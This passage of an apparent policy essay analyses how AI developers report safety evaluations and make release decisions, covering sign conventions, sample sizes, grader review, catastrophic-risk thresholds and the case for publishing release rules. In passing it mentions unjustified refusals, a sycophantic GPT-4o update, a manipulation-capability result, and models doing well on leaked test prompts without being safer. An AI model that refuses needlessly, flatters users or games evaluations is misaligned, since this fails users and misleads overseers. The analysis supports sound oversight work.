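The card marks improvements in green and regressions in red but doesn't define the minus sign in words for every row. In the three safety rows, a minus seems to mean an improvement. Google adds "non-egregious" only to the two positive changes, which makes sense if they are increases in violations. A footnote defines a positive number as an improvement for tone, which would be unnecessary if that were true of every row. Google also says the new model did better on safety overall, and the three safety changes add up to −0.12, which is consistent with that only if a minus is an improvement.

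By the same logic, −0.08% most likely means slightly fewer unjustified refusals. There is some doubt because the row's description refers to the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", and a decrease in that ability would be a change for the worse.

A change of 0.08 points in either direction is too small to interpret without the number of prompts. If the two models differed on 1% of the prompts, Google would need about 60,000 prompts for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Even if every disagreement went the same way, Google would need at least 6,250 prompts, because a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least five disagreements, and five is 0.08% of 6,250. Without the underlying rates, readers also can't tell whether 0.08 points is a large or tiny share of all refusals.

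Google DeepMind expects its automated results to vary, so people review the flagged content. The reviewers found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. A false positive is a mistake by the grader, but a violation that isn't egregious is still a violation. Because Google combines the two, readers can't work out how much of the measured loss was real. The card mentions review only of losses, which would favour the new model if the old model's results got no such review.

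Google does apply a pass mark in one area, child safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the "required launch thresholds" that expert teams had developed. The model card doesn't give the threshold values, so readers can't tell how strict they are or by how much the model passed.

### Thresholds for extreme risks

All three companies publish thresholds for catastrophic risks, but these mostly measure what a model can do. Anthropic asks whether a model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon and, at a higher level, whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It judged that Fable 5.1 had reached the first level but not the second, and released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity level, Critical, and released it with stronger protections. In both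 cases, crossing a threshold led to more safeguards but did not stop the release.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, as a buffer. The range between the two is something like an "undecided" zone. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model will reach the critical level before the next regular test. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro further and concluded that this model was still below the critical level.

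Anthropic also reached an undecided result for Fable 5.1. A version of the model without safety training scored within the range linked to the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. It then released the model, whereas the rules in the earlier sections keep the incumbent in service after an undecided result. The default action after such a result matters as much as the threshold, though Anthropic may have had good reasons for the release, since a test that every strong model passes provides little evidence about any of them.

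Company policies specify who decides on these extreme risks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Neither policy specifies who chooses between more refusals and more harmful answers in ordinary use. Anthropic says outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, and Google uses testers from outside the team that develops the model.

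In presenting these results, none of the three companies states a margin for the change in harm or refusals, or how much additional refusal it would accept for a given reduction in harm. They may use such figures internally. Google, for example, has binding child-safety thresholds but does not publish their values.

### The case for publishing the rule

A public rule would let outsiders check that a developer hadn't chosen its standard to fit the results. Fable 5.1's figures support a hold, a release or an undecided result, depending on the setting and the older model used for comparison. The choice of grader can also affect the decision. An honest developer benefits from a public rule too, because without one, readers can't tell its judgement from an excuse.

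The margins and exchange rates a developer chooses also affect people who have no say in them, including victims of misuse and users whose questions go unanswered. Both groups have reason to want to know how the developer weighs their interests. Companies that build on the API also need this information to decide which safeguards to add.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists another update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, three weeks after the previous one. A team that makes a fresh judgement every few weeks can lower its standards gradually without anyone noticing. A published limit on total change, measured from a fixed older model, would make this drift visible.

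### The case for judgement and confidentiality

The strongest objection to a published release rule is that it covers only the problems its writers expected. Publishing OpenAI's required tests would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because none of them measured sycophancy. A company that had publicly promised to release any model that passed would have found it even harder to act on its testers' unease. But a rule can set minimum conditions without promising a release. If the developer may withhold a model that passes and must publish a reason for releasing one that fails, it can still use the judgement that would have helped with GPT-4o.

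Developers have better reason to keep their test prompts secret than their release rule. Published prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then do well on them without being safer. Attackers can also learn from them which requests the developer checks. Publishing a rule that refusals may rise by at most one percentage point does not help anyone build a weapon. Publishing exact limits for particular dangerous capabilities is less clearly safe, because attackers could target those with a high tolerated failure rate.

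Developers also have a legal and public-relations reason to stay vague. If a developer stated that one harmful answer is as bad as 40 needless refusals, lawyers and journalists could easily quote it after a death. In 1973, Ford gave US regulators an analysis that valued each death at about $200,000 and weighed the total against the cost of an $11 part for every vehicle. The document became notorious, although the regulators had supplied the figure for a death. A company that expects similar criticism may refuse to write down any exchange rate, and it will then make the same trade-offs less carefully. Publishing only the break-even rate, at which the two models would be equally good, avoids part of this problem.

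Publishing the margin could also weaken the rule. A developer that fears the embarrassment of missing its own margin has a reason to set a loose one, and competitors might then match the loosest one published. Even so, critics can challenge a loose margin only if it is public.

A developer can commit to a rule before testing without making it public yet. It could give the rule to an outside auditor or publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word does. When the developer later publishes the rule, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text is the original. The developer must publish exactly one hash for each release decision and later reveal every rule, including those for models it held back. Otherwise it could prepare several rules and reveal only the one that supports the decision it prefers.

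None of these objections applies to basic reporting. Anthropic could define ± and give the number of prompts without helping attackers or competitors. OpenAI could print the size of each category's test set beside the word "comparable", and Google could add intervals and a sentence about the signs. All three could report two more numbers per test, the number of prompts that only the old model failed and the number that only the new model failed, so that readers could calculate a paired interval. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a change log, and developers could use such a log to record any later change to a margin, a grader or the comparison model.
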